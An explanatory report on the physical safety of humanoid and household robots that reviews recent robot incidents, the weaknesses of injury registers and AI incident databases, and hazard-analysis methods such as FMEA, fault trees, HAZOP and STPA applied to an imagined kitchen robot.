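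Lim describes such shows as programmed movements, so the kick was probably scripted. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended", and *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) also calls the kick accidental. If the robot was following its routine, the danger came from running it with a child within reach, and a more reliable robot would still have kicked him. The reports don't say whether the organisers had set up a barrier, or whether an operator who could stop the show was watching.

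Lim puts the G1's kicking force at about 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a 10 kg object, but 100 newtons is about the weight of a 10 kg object at rest. The harm from a kick also depends on how fast the foot is moving, how long contact lasts and where it lands. Lim also cites experts who warned that such a force could damage a small child's internal organs, so the boy's apparent recovery doesn't show that the kick was harmless.

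It was at least the second such case that year. In March, a G1 swung its arm during a dance at a Chinese festival and injured a child, according to Lim. Infobae describes what is probably the same event, in which the robot turned unexpectedly towards the front row with one arm extended, hit one child in the face and brushed another's face. Neither account explains the turn. The robot may have drifted from its starting position, lost its footing or followed a routine planned for a larger stage.

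### A dancing robot in a hot-pot restaurant

A humanoid robot entertaining diners at a Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino, California, hit a table and knocked plates and chopsticks off it. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026) dates the event to a few weeks before 18 March. The American Bazaar reports that three employees struggled to pull the robot away by a strap on its neck, and that it looked like an AgiBot X2. TechSpot reports no injuries.

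The restaurant, Haidilao, denied any malfunction. It said that a guest had asked for the robot to come closer to the table than usual, and that the lack of space affected its movement, according to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*. Ngo, citing The Mercury News, reports that an employee said somebody had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance. Both explanations can be true, since a more vigorous dance does more damage when the robot is too close to a table.

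The company said the robot's movements were preprogrammed, which would make this another scripted routine. OECD's *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* (2026), another AI-generated summary, instead describes the actions as autonomous or semi-autonomous. The company knows its robot better, but it also had a reason to deny a fault. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* reports that it was unclear whether a software glitch contributed.

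A more important problem was that the staff could not stop the robot quickly. KTVU reports that it kept marching in place while three people held it, and that they eventually deactivated it. The American Bazaar suggests that it may have had a kill switch that the staff didn't know how to use. A commenter quoted by TechSpot asked why it had no big red button on its back, and worried about relying on a phone app in an emergency. None of these reports establishes which controls it had, but an emergency stop that the staff couldn't find or operate would not have protected the people at the table. Diners at a hot-pot restaurant cook in boiling broth at the table, so the same blow could have scalded someone.

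### Cases since July 2026

According to Mint, makers of humanoids said in July 2026 that they knew of no case in which a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed someone. News reports from the following months describe more incidents in which humanoids hit or nearly hit people, but no serious injuries.

In September, a robot in China kicked towards the engineer operating it by remote control and knocked the controller from his hands. He recovered it and regained control, according to Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns*. Nobody was hurt, and neither the developers nor the authorities had announced a cause. The engineer was within the robot's reach, so a single kick could leave nobody controlling it.

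In another case from that month, a customer in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, pushed a humanoid that the shop used as an attraction. The robot moved towards him, making kicking movements, until employees stopped it. Some viewers of the footage called this retaliation. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) points out that the movements could have come from programming, contact sensors or a remote operator. Kiến Thức adds automatic balancing as a possible cause, and found no report of an injury. The footage alone can't show which explanation is right.

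Infobae's November article also describes an unidentified humanoid that hit several people, none of them reported seriously injured, supposedly on its first day in a workplace, possibly in Indonesia. The worst injury in the article came from an industrial robot at Tesla's factory in Texas, which pinned an engineer and dug its metal claws into his back and arm. Someone had forgotten to switch off one of three robots on the line, a failure also seen in the older factory cases.

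The makers' statement is therefore consistent with public reports up to early November, but it is weak evidence of safety. Makers have an interest in their robots appearing safe, they know only about injuries reported to them, and Mint's report doesn't define "seriously hurt". The robots are also changing. The G1 weighs 35 kg, according to Infobae, but Mint reports that some humanoids now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kg), which gives them about 2.6 times the kinetic energy at the same speed. Even a clean record for small robots on stage would be limited evidence about the safety of large ones in homes.

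### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, claims that the company's robots are dangerous and that it fired him for saying so. He sued in federal court in northern California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that the company rejected several of his safety proposals because it wanted to reach the market quickly.

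Thubron reports more of Gruendel's allegations in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls*. Gruendel says he warned Figure AI's chief executive and chief engineer that the robots could fracture a human skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot cut a gash a quarter of an inch (about 6 mm) deep in a steel refrigerator door. He had prepared a safety plan for two prospective investors, and he claims the company "gutted" it the same month it closed a large funding round. Figure AI says it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false.

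Thubron and Bloomberg Law reported on the lawsuit when it was filed, before a court had tested either side's account. It is unclear whether the case has since gone to trial, settled or ended another way. Nobody claims that a robot injured a person, but OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* classes the matter as an incident, a label that depends heavily on a database's rules. Force measurements and records of the refrigerator malfunction would help to settle the technical dispute, but they would not establish why Figure AI dismissed the plaintiff.

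### Who is exposed in a home

None of these humanoid events happened in a private home. The same movement could do more harm in a home than in a factory, partly because of who is there. Factory workers are adults fit enough for the job, while a home may contain a toddler, an older adult who falls easily, a visitor who has never seen the robot, or a dog.

Height alone can change which part of the body a robot hits. A two-year-old is a little under 90 cm tall and a dining table is about 75 cm high, so the toddler's head is just above the surface where a kitchen robot's grippers work. A swing that would hit an adult's hip could hit the child's face. An older adult may be at more risk from losing balance than from the blow, because a push that would only make a factory worker step back could make them fall and break a hip. A cat asleep against the robot's wheels may be below the view of every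 camera.

An employer can also teach workers how to stop a robot, forbid them to reach into it and assign someone to check that they follow the rules, but a family has no safety officer. A parent may order the kitchen robot to clear the table while a toddler who can't understand a warning is in its path. Even in a business, one guest's request brought the Haidilao robot too close to a table. People at home will move furniture, invite visitors and ask for new tasks every day, and no one will check whether the robot is still within its operating conditions.

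It is also hard to fence off a robot in a home. Kiến Thức recommends a separate operating area, a safe distance, an emergency stop and trained staff for humanoids in public places. A shop or theatre could do all of this. In a small kitchen, a robot that stayed well away from people could not hand anyone a plate, and shutting it in would keep the family out of the room. People are also at home at all hours, including when they are asleep or ill.

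When a robot is controlled remotely, mistakes by someone outside the home can also cause harm. NEO's remote operators depend on the robot's cameras and connection. An intruder who took over that connection might be able to move the robot's arms. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity.

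Accidents at home are also easier to miss. Many American employers must report severe injuries, but families don't have to. If a kitchen robot knocks over a toddler and the child needs stitches, the case enters NEISS only if the family goes to a participating hospital. If the child is unhurt, the only record may be in the robot's logs, which only the manufacturer may be able to read.

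## What can incident records tell us about a new kind of robot?

NIOSH (2017) announced that its researchers had found 61 robot-related deaths at US workplaces between 1992 and 2015, or 2.5 a year. Layne, at the same institute, later searched a period two years longer and found only 41, or 1.6 a year. According to ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017), the first count came from the federal death register that Layne also used, so Layne's count must leave out at least 20 of the original cases. The announcement gave no method and Layne's paper doesn't mention the earlier total, so outsiders can't tell which ones.

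The two searches probably used different criteria for what counts as a robot death. Layne notes that there is no clear definition of a robot, and the register doesn't include one.

### Finding robots by keyword

The register has no code for robots alone. Surgical robots, for example, share a code with X-ray machines. Researchers search by keyword instead, which returns irrelevant cases and misses some relevant ones.

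Some incident records that mention robots don't describe robot accidents. OSHA's list of accidents under the keyword "Robot" includes a death from natural causes and a finger lost while taking a tyre off its rim. In Ohio, reviewers rejected 1,323 of their 2,399 matches. Layne left out deaths where the description mentioned robots only as part of the person's usual job. If the 2017 figure includes such deaths, it is too high.

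Layne also thinks the later search missed some deaths, and suggests that searching for words such as "manipulator" and "effector" might have found more. Deaths involving new kinds of robot could be even harder to find. The register leaves out brand names, so a description that called the machine only "Digit" would lose the one word that identified it. When Layne wrote, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the register, was considering separate codes for robots. These would make counting much easier, but they would not distinguish a robot running a learned policy from one following a programmed path. Layne thinks most of the 41 deaths involved traditional industrial robots.

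### What short descriptions leave out

Even a confirmed robot case may lack the facts an engineer needs. In 352 of the 1,076 Ohio claims (33%), Suresh and colleagues could not tell whether the robot had power, and in 590 (55%) they could not tell whether it was in a cage. They identified 150 caged robots, but the true number could be anywhere from 150 to 740, depending on how many of the unclear cases involved a cage. That is 14% to 69% of the claims, a range too wide to show whether cages prevent injuries. An engineer would also need to know how many of Ohio's robots were in cages.

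Many injuries never reach a register. Suresh and colleagues note that workers may not file a claim because they fear retaliation, can't afford to miss work or don't understand the system. OSHA's *Severe Injury Report* describes the agency's totals as "significantly underreported". Employers have to report a hospital stay only if it begins within 24 hours of the accident, so a worker who is hit on the head and enters hospital two days later may not be counted.

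### Deaths per year and deaths per robot

A count of injuries becomes a rate only when somebody divides it by a measure of use, and the choice of measure can reverse the trend. Layne found 19 deaths in 1992–2004 and 22 in 2005–2017, a rise of 16%. Layne also reports that annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. If they grew in a straight line, they averaged about 123,000 a year in the first period and 312,500 in the second. Each period lasted 13 years, so the deaths per robot installed are

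$$\frac{19}{13 \times 123{,}000} \approx \frac{1.2}{100{,}000} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{22}{13 \times 312{,}500} \approx \frac{0.54}{100{,}000}$$

For the same 41 deaths, the rate per year rose by 16% but the rate per robot fell by 54%. If installations instead grew by a steady percentage, the rate per robot fell by 62%.

These figures illustrate the problem but don't measure risk, because they divide American deaths by the number of new robots installed worldwide rather than the number in use in America. Deaths per robot probably did fall, though. They fell if the number of robots in American workplaces grew by more than 16% between the two periods, which is very likely. The rise in the number of deaths is small enough that it could be due to chance or to fuller incident descriptions in later years.

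In NIOSH's 2017 announcement, division director Dawn Castillo said she expected deaths to increase because companies were using more robots. The number of deaths could rise for this reason even if every robot became safer.

A lower injury rate per robot also doesn't mean that people near the robot are safer. Suppose a fenced welding arm runs 6,000 hours a year, with someone inside the fence for 20 of them, and the kitchen robot runs 300 hours, always with somebody within reach. If both injure people equally often per running hour, an hour inside the fence is 300 times as dangerous as an hour near the kitchen robot. The most useful denominator would be running hours with a person within reach, but none of the injury studies had that figure.

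Companies occasionally publish their robots' hours of use. In July 2016, a Knightscope K5 security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in California. The AI Incident Database, an online archive of reported harms involving AI, quotes the company as saying that its robots had operated for over 35,000 hours and travelled over 25,000 miles, typically at about 1 mph, with no earlier incident reported. Covering that distance at that speed would take about 25,000 hours, so the robots may have stood still for much of the remaining time. With one collision in 35,000 hours, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one in 6,300 hours to one in 1.4 million.

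### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor seem better suited to new robots than workplace injury registers are, because they are designed to cover AI and include incidents involving members of the public. The two collect cases in very different ways.

| | Injury registers | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies cases | Employers, workers, medical examiners, government files | Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it | A news service, whose articles language models sort |
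| What qualifies | A work injury above a set threshold | Alleged harm or near harm in which AI played a part | Actual harm (an incident) or plausible harm (a hazard) |
| Robot cases | 41 deaths, 77 severe accidents and 1,076 claims in the three US studies | No fixed total, as it depends on editors' tags | No separate total, as one label covers robots, sensors and IT hardware |

An entry in either database does not confirm that an incident happened as reported. The AI Incident Database records public allegations without judging every claim, according to Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026). The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that the OECD does not independently verify the articles.

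The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are both large, but most of their entries have nothing to do with robots. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a collection of more than 750 incidents of all kinds. The OECD's methodology gives the monitor's daily intake as around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another.

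Press attention strongly affects which incidents enter the databases and how prominent they become. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 30* has 28 reports about Tesla factory robots that performed poorly and left the company 500 cars a week short of its target, while the database has five reports on the boy kicked in Xinjiang. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) covers a kick that hurt an engineer while the robot copied his movements. The video spread widely, and Elon Musk commented on it. If a warehouse worker had the same injury and there was no video, it would probably appear in neither database.

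*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the coverage in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* into 14 themes and finds that some gain attention over time while others fade. A rise in robot entries could therefore mean more accidents, more robots or more interest in robots. The monitor's front page shows that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI.

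The date in an incident record can also reflect when the press covered an incident rather than when it happened. AI Incident Database's *Tesla workers* gives November 2021 as the date an engineer was injured at Tesla's Texas factory. OECD's *Tesla Factory Robot Attacks Engineer, Causing Serious Injury* (2023) lists the same injury under December 2023, when the press reported it. The OECD entry describes the robot only as "likely AI-enabled or automated", so anyone counting injuries caused by AI would have to guess whether to include this one.

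### One event, several entries

Counting OECD entries is a poor way to count events. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) and OECD's *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* (2025) appeared three days apart in May 2025. They seem to describe the same thrashing robot as the other May entry and the July one, which would make four entries for one event. Such duplicates are likely because the monitor collects articles on an event for only four days, and OECD acknowledges that later articles may be recorded as a separate event. By contrast, OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) puts several robots that crashed, thrashed or broke at the waist into a single entry.

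The labels are no more reliable. The OECD defines an incident as an event that caused actual harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly have done so. Yet OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) labels its event an incident and tags it as physical injury, while stating that nobody reported an injury. A researcher who filtered the monitor for physical injuries would count that case.

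The AI Incident Database handles duplicates better, since its editors attach every report on an event to one record. But its rule on near misses usually excludes events that a built-in safeguard contained. Atherton and McGregor count it as near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. This makes sense for an archive of harm, but a safety engineer needs to know how often the safeguard had to act. A protective stop that works 99 times in 100 will fail about once a year if there are 100 emergencies a year, and about 100 times if there are 10,000.

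### Which accidents will learned robots repeat?

Unexpected restarts will almost certainly remain a hazard, since a learned robot with the driverless forklift's restart rule would be just as dangerous. People will also keep reaching in to clear faults, perhaps more often than before. At the published success rates of 80 to 90 percent, a robot that attempted 20 tasks a day would fail two to four times, and each failure would give someone a reason to put a hand near the gripper. A robot that has learned to try again after a miss might move while the hand is still there. The danger of being trapped against a wall or post also remains, because it depends on force and layout.

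Accidents during programming may become rarer, because a person who records demonstrations through a headset can stand out of reach, whereas engineers have traditionally stood beside a live robot arm to teach it a path. Some jams might also disappear if the robot learns to free a snagged tablecloth by itself. Lighter machines should crush fewer people than hydraulic die-casting robots do, although the advantage is smaller for the heaviest humanoids. These changes are plausible, but the records contain too few robots with learned behavior to test them.

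Other accidents have no clear precedent in the injury studies. Unlike a programmed arm, a robot that takes instructions can misunderstand a request. It can also create a semantic hazard, where the danger lies in what the task means, such as correctly handing a knife to a toddler. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) add in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that an error in a long task may stay hidden until a later step. The kitchen robot might misjudge a hot pot as cold when it plans the job, carry the pot across the room with no visible fault, and burn the older adult when it hands the pot over.

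A software update is another new source of accidents. A change to the policy could give thousands of robots the same dangerous behavior overnight, whereas a badly placed post endangers people at one plant.

Existing records would probably miss many of these injuries. If the kitchen robot leaves a knife on a low counter and the toddler finds it an hour later, the hospital will record a cut from a knife. A search for "robot" would miss that injury, so the lack of such cases in the records is very weak evidence that they don't happen.

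### What a robot should record

Suppose the kitchen robot is carrying a plate, and as it turns away from the table, its base pushes the toddler over. The child sits down hard but isn't hurt. The accompanying table shows an invented record of the event.

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version | Installed the previous day | Whether an update changed the behaviour, and which other robots have it |
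| Instruction and subtask | "Clear the table"; "put the plate in the sink" | Whether the robot misread the request |
| Control mode | Autonomous | Whether a person was steering or coaching |
| Sensor log | Images and joint readings from 30 s before contact to 10 s after | Whether the child was visible, and to which camera |
| Proposed and executed action | Policy requested 0.8 m/s; base moved at 0.3 m/s | Whether a safeguard changed the movement |
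| State of the safety functions | Speed limit active; rear contact sensor disconnected | Which protections were available, and when they acted |
| Hours of use | 410 in total, 290 with a person nearby | How often such events happen |

Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number, which would have helped in Ohio. The model number is not enough for a robot that uses a learned policy, because two robots of the same model can run different policies, and one of them may be following a script or a remote operator. The difference between the action the policy proposed and the action the robot executed matters most for judging the policy. In the example, the safeguard cut the speed by more than half, which cut the kinetic energy by 86% because energy depends on the square of speed. A record of only the executed movement would make the policy look gentler than it was.

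Near misses are more common than injuries, so they can reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt, but they are also easier to miscount. If families report more of them this year than last, the robots may have become worse, or the families may have become more attentive. Recording near misses automatically, using a fixed trigger such as any contact with a person or any protective stop, would make the two years comparable.

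A trigger still saves only events that the robot detects. If a child jumps out of the way behind a robot with no working rear sensor, the robot saves no record of it. Developers could partly fill that gap by giving the household a button to record such events and by reviewing a random sample of the robot's ordinary running time.

### Privacy, liability and cost

Privacy is a serious objection to keeping a sensor log in a home. The log could hold pictures of a child in pyjamas or a family argument, and visitors won't have agreed to being recorded. The robot could overwrite its recordings every minute or so, save a clip only when something triggers it, and keep that clip in the home until the family agrees to share it. Blurring faces would also help, though blurring whole bodies might hide where the child's hand was.

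Storing clips costs little compared with paying people to review them. A 40-second clip from four cameras, each recording at 2 megabits a second, takes up 40 megabytes. If 10,000 robots each save one clip a day and a reviewer spends two minutes on each, the reviews take 333 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 42 people. A maker would have to sort the clips automatically and have people check the worst, plus a sample of the rest to find out what the sorting missed.

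Liability is harder to deal with, because a good record can be used as evidence against whoever made it. Employers already face a similar problem when they report injuries to OSHA. Between 2015 and 2021, OSHA inspected an average of 33% of workplaces that reported a severe injury, and 48% of those that reported an amputation. These inspections protect workers, but they also give careless employers a reason not to report injuries.

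NIOSH and its state partners in the US investigate deaths at work to learn from them rather than to assign blame. Schoonover and colleagues describe these investigations as voluntary and anonymous. The forklift case became public through one of them, with enough detail for other warehouses to act on it. But a family choosing a robot would want to know which company's machine had knocked a child over, and anonymous reports leave that out. A reasonable compromise would be to keep near-miss reports confidential and publish injury reports with the maker's name.

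Aviation is the usual model for learning from incidents. The AI Incident Database reports that air deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and credits the industry's constant examination of its own failures for part of the improvement. Better engines and navigation must also have helped, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of incident reporting. Aviation also has trained crews, relatively few operators and crashes that are hard to hide, and none of this is true of kitchen robots in private homes.

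The denominator for incident rates is easier to copy from aviation. Airlines count passenger miles, and the maker of a connected robot could similarly count hours of use. It could publish those hours by policy version and control mode, alongside the number of protective stops and injuries, without releasing any images from users' homes.

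## How does hazard analysis find what could go wrong?

A new kind of robot has almost no accident history, so engineers have to look for its hazards before anybody gets hurt. They start from a description of the machine, its tasks and the people nearby, then list the dangerous situations that could arise, their possible causes and what should prevent them. Machines with a clean record need this analysis too. ISO 12100, the basic international standard for machinery safety, warns designers not to presume that risk is low because accidents have been few or minor (ISO, 2010).

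### The ISO 12100 cycle

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, gives designers five steps to take in order:

1. Set the limits of the machine, including who will use it, where and for how long.
2. Identify the hazards and the situations that expose people to them.
3. Estimate the risk of each.
4. Decide whether that risk needs reducing.
5. Remove the hazard or reduce its risk.

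The designer then repeats the steps as needed, because a protective measure can create a new hazard. For example, a cover over the kitchen robot's gripper might pinch fingers as it closes.

The kitchen robot's limits would include the reach of its arms, the life of its battery and everyone who might be in the room. ISO expects designers to consider visitors and children, who may know very little about the machine. Designers also have to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means unintended uses that people will predictably try, such as a child riding on the base.

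ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as the edge of the knife, and a hazardous situation as one that exposes a person to a hazard. The robot holding a knife within the toddler's reach is called a hazard here, but would be a hazardous situation in ISO's terms.

In a draft revision of the standard, ISO (2025) breaks the likelihood of harm into three parts: people's exposure to the hazard, the chance that something goes wrong, and people's ability to avoid the harm. For example, the kitchen robot might carry a hot pot at every meal and rarely drop it, but if it did, a toddler probably couldn't jump back from the spill as an adult could. Designers seldom have the data to put reliable numbers on all three parts, and ISO accepts that many estimates will be qualitative. It advises designers to put their resources into reducing risk rather than estimating it with absolute precision.

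That draft failed a vote in late 2025, according to *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, a guide by the software company IBF Solutions. One of the French labour ministry's objections was that the draft's new term "tolerable risk" could let designers end risk reduction early. ISO (2026) opened another draft for comment until 14 September 2026. The 2010 edition was still current in August.

### Design first, warnings last

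To reduce a risk, designers must first try changing the design itself, then adding safeguards such as guards and sensors, and finally giving users information such as warnings and instructions. ISO explains this order in its draft by noting that a design feature is likely to keep working, whereas even a good safeguard can fail or be bypassed, and people may not follow instructions. Only a design change can remove a hazard altogether.

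Gearing that capped the robot's base at 0.3 m/s would cut its kinetic energy from 30 joules to 2.7, whatever speed the policy commanded. A sensor that slows the robot to 0.3 m/s near people achieves the same reduction when it works, but if it fails to detect the toddler, the robot still has all 30 joules. A page in the manual telling parents to keep children away doesn't change the robot's speed.

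The slower robot would take 200 seconds instead of 60 to drive 60 m back and forth between the table and the sink. ISO ranks safety above function, usability and cost, but warns in its draft that people have a reason to bypass measures that slow them down. A family that loses patience with the robot may go back to carrying hot pots past the toddler.

ISO 12100 doesn't cover harm to pets or damage to property, so it doesn't address the risk to a cat asleep against the robot's wheels. It also leaves designers to choose how to find hazards. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) calls the standard's procedures "quite generic" and not specific to the problems of robots. Manjunath, Kranz and colleagues note in *Taxonomy for Early Safety Analysis of Human-Robot Interaction* that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, doesn't prescribe a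 technique either. Engineers therefore choose from several established methods.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst asks how each part of the machine could fail and what would happen if it did. For example, the kitchen robot's gripper motor could lose power while holding the hot pot, and the pot would fall. The cable to the rear contact sensor could break, and then the base would not stop if it pushed against a person.

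Analysts often rank these entries by a risk priority number, which is the product of three scores, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Suppose the falling pot scores 9, 2 and 3, while a worn wheel that makes the robot squeak scores 2, 8 and 4. The results are

$$9 \times 2 \times 3 = 54 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2 \times 8 \times 4 = 64$$

so the squeak ranks above the scald. Analysts have to look at severity separately to avoid this mistake. *Safety Assessment of Human-Robot Collaborations Using Failure Mode* combines the numbers with a bow-tie diagram, which shows the causes of an event on one side and its consequences on the other, to give more weight to what people do in a shared assembly task.

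Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) suits motors, cables and sensors, which break in familiar ways. It is less useful for software, which doesn't wear out, and ISO's definition of failure does not apply to items consisting only of software. If a robot's policy puts a knife on a low counter, no part has failed, so the analyst has no failure to record.

### Fault tree analysis

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from the accident and works out what combination of events would cause it. The branches meet at an AND gate if the accident needs all of them, and at an OR gate if any one is enough.

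Suppose the toddler steps in front of the moving base. For the robot to hit the child, the policy must fail to react and the protective stop must also fail. The stop can fail because its sensor misses the child, a relay sticks or the brakes don't work. With invented probabilities of 1 in 100 for the policy, 1 in 1,000 for the sensor and 1 in 100,000 each for the relay and the brakes, the chance of a collision is

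$$0.01 \times (0.001 + 0.00001 + 0.00001) \approx 0.00001$$

or about 1 in 100,000. If this happened once a day in each of 10,000 homes, there would be about 37 collisions a year.

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the policy and the stop fail independently. Suppose they share a camera, and the sensor misses the child only when steam has fogged the lens. The policy can't detect the child then either, so the chance of a collision rises to about 1 in 1,000, and the same homes have about 3,650 collisions a year, rather than the 37 an analyst would calculate without considering steam.

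Failure estimates used in practice can be misleading. The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

### HAZOP guide words

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, dates from the 1960s, and the chemical industry still uses it. A team takes each step of the intended process and uses guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to work out what could happen if the step went differently. If the kitchen robot should drive to the sink at 0.3 m/s, the team might consider a harder collision under "more" and the robot backing into someone under "reverse".

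In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) used SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems, and adapted its five guide words to robots. The table below applies them to one step, in which the kitchen robot opens its gripper once the hot pot is resting on the table.

| Guide word | What happens instead | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
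| Omission | The gripper stays closed | The arm pulls the pot off the table as it withdraws |
| Commission | The gripper opens with no command to do so | The pot falls on the way to the table |
| Early | The gripper opens before the pot is resting on the table | The pot tips over |
| Late | The gripper opens after the arm has started to withdraw | The pot ends up at the table's edge |
| Value | The gripper opens only halfway | The handle catches and the pot follows the arm |

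A team can look for hazards by asking how the robot could deviate from its intended behaviour. This covers more than breakdowns, since a gripper can open early with every part intact. But it can miss hazards in the intended behaviour itself. If the design says that cutlery goes on the low counter, putting a knife there isn't a deviation, even if a child can reach it.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

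In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst asks which commands would be dangerous, in what circumstances, and why the system might give them. The analyst doesn't assume that anything has to break or deviate from the design for this to happen.

Hazard analysis needs to find accidents that can happen even when no single part fails. Leveson and Thomas give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The touchdown sensors on the spacecraft's landing legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected behaviour, but nobody had included it in the software requirements, so the software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 m above the surface.

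In an STPA, the analyst defines the losses and hazards, models the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions and then works out the scenarios that could lead to them.

### Losses and hazards in the kitchen

In STPA, a loss is anything the people concerned would find unacceptable. For the kitchen robot, losses would include injury to a person, injury to a pet and damage to the home. STPA can therefore cover injury to pets, which ISO 12100 leaves out.

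Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage, each describing a state of the whole system rather than a faulty part. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because it doesn't specify the danger. The kitchen robot could have five:

- *Fast approach*: the robot moves towards a person or pet too fast to stop in time.
- *Trapping*: the robot presses a person or pet against something, or grips part of their body.
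- *Dangerous object in reach*: the robot holds or leaves something sharp or hot where the toddler can touch it.
- *Dropped load*: the robot lets go of something hot, heavy or sharp with nothing to support it.
- *Blocked way*: the robot stands where it stops someone from leaving the room.

All five hazards could injure a person, and a fast approach or a dropped load could injure the cat or damage the home. Reversing each hazard gives a first set of safety constraints, such as "the robot must be able to stop before it reaches a person". A constraint can also cover what the robot must do after the hazard occurs. For example, if the robot traps someone, it must release them. The die-casting robot in Michigan failed to do this because it kept pressing after it had stalled.

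### Who or what controls the robot

The control structure shows which people and components give commands, and what feedback they receive.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Household member | Instruction, stop, resume | What they see and hear |
| Subtask stage of the policy | Next subtask, as text | Images from all four cameras, joint readings |
| Movement stage of the policy | Targets for the arms, grippers and torso; base speed | Forward and wrist images, joint readings |
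| Motor controllers | Motor torque | Joint positions and speeds |
| Protective stop | Brake the base and cut motor power | Its own distance sensor |
| Maker | Software updates, speed limits | Logs and complaints |

This table shows two problems besides the movement stage's missing rear view. The household member can tell the robot to resume without knowing why it stopped. The movement stage and the protective stop both control the base, so somebody has to decide what happens when the stop ends. If the robot finishes the interrupted action chunk, it makes a movement chosen before the room changed.

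### Nine unsafe control actions

A control action can be unsafe in four ways, as *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes from the handbook. The controller may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when doing so causes a hazard, give it too early, too late or out of order, or apply it for too long or too short a time. The analyst checks every command against all four. These are nine of the results for the kitchen robot.

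| Command | When it is unsafe | How it is unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The toddler steps in front of the moving base | Not given | Fast approach |
| Put the object down | The object is a knife and the toddler can reach the surface | Given | Dangerous object in reach |
| Resume | Someone's hand is still near the gripper after they have cleared a snag | Given | Trapping |
| Stop | The base is across the doorway and the older adult needs to get out | Given | Blocked way |
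| Open the gripper | The pot is not yet resting on the table | Too early | Dropped load |
| Stop | The toddler is less than 0.3 m ahead and the base is at full speed | Too late | Fast approach |
| Lift the plate | A knife is still lying on it | Out of order | Dropped load |
| Drive the base | The robot has already pinned someone against a cabinet | Too long | Trapping |
| Grip the pot | The protective stop cuts motor power while the pot is in the air | Ended too soon | Dropped load |

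In the knife example, every component works as designed, including the motors that place the knife exactly on target. The fault is in the requirements, because nobody specified that some objects must stay out of a child's reach. A fault tree could include this case only if the analyst had already thought of "toddler picks up knife" as an accident to explain.

Leaving the knife on the table would not solve the problem. The toddler is taller than the table, and the parents may have left the knife there because they expected the robot to clear it.

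### From unsafe commands to safety constraints

The analyst must next explain how each unsafe action could happen. Leveson and Thomas distinguish reasons a controller might give an unsafe command from reasons a safe command might not work.

Old information is a common reason for an unsafe command. Gao and colleagues give the example of a grasp that relies on an outdated position estimate and becomes dangerous when a hand enters the workspace. The late stop in the table could have the same cause. Suppose the policy itself has to trigger the stop, using images that may be 0.3 s old. The distance the base needs is

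$$d = v\,(t_{\text{image}} + t_{\text{reaction}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is its speed, *t* the two delays and *a* its braking deceleration. At 1.0 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 s and braking at 2.5 m/s², this comes to 0.6 m, twice the distance in the original description of the robot.

A correct stop command might not work on wet tiles. If the tiles halve the base's deceleration, it needs 0.8 m to stop, but at 0.3 m/s it would need only 0.16 m. Slowing down therefore protects the toddler against both the old image and the wet tiles.

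A simple way to keep the robot from dropping the pot is to use a gripper that stays closed without power. But it would also keep hold of a finger after a stop, so the designer has to repeat the ISO cycle and add a way to open the gripper by hand.

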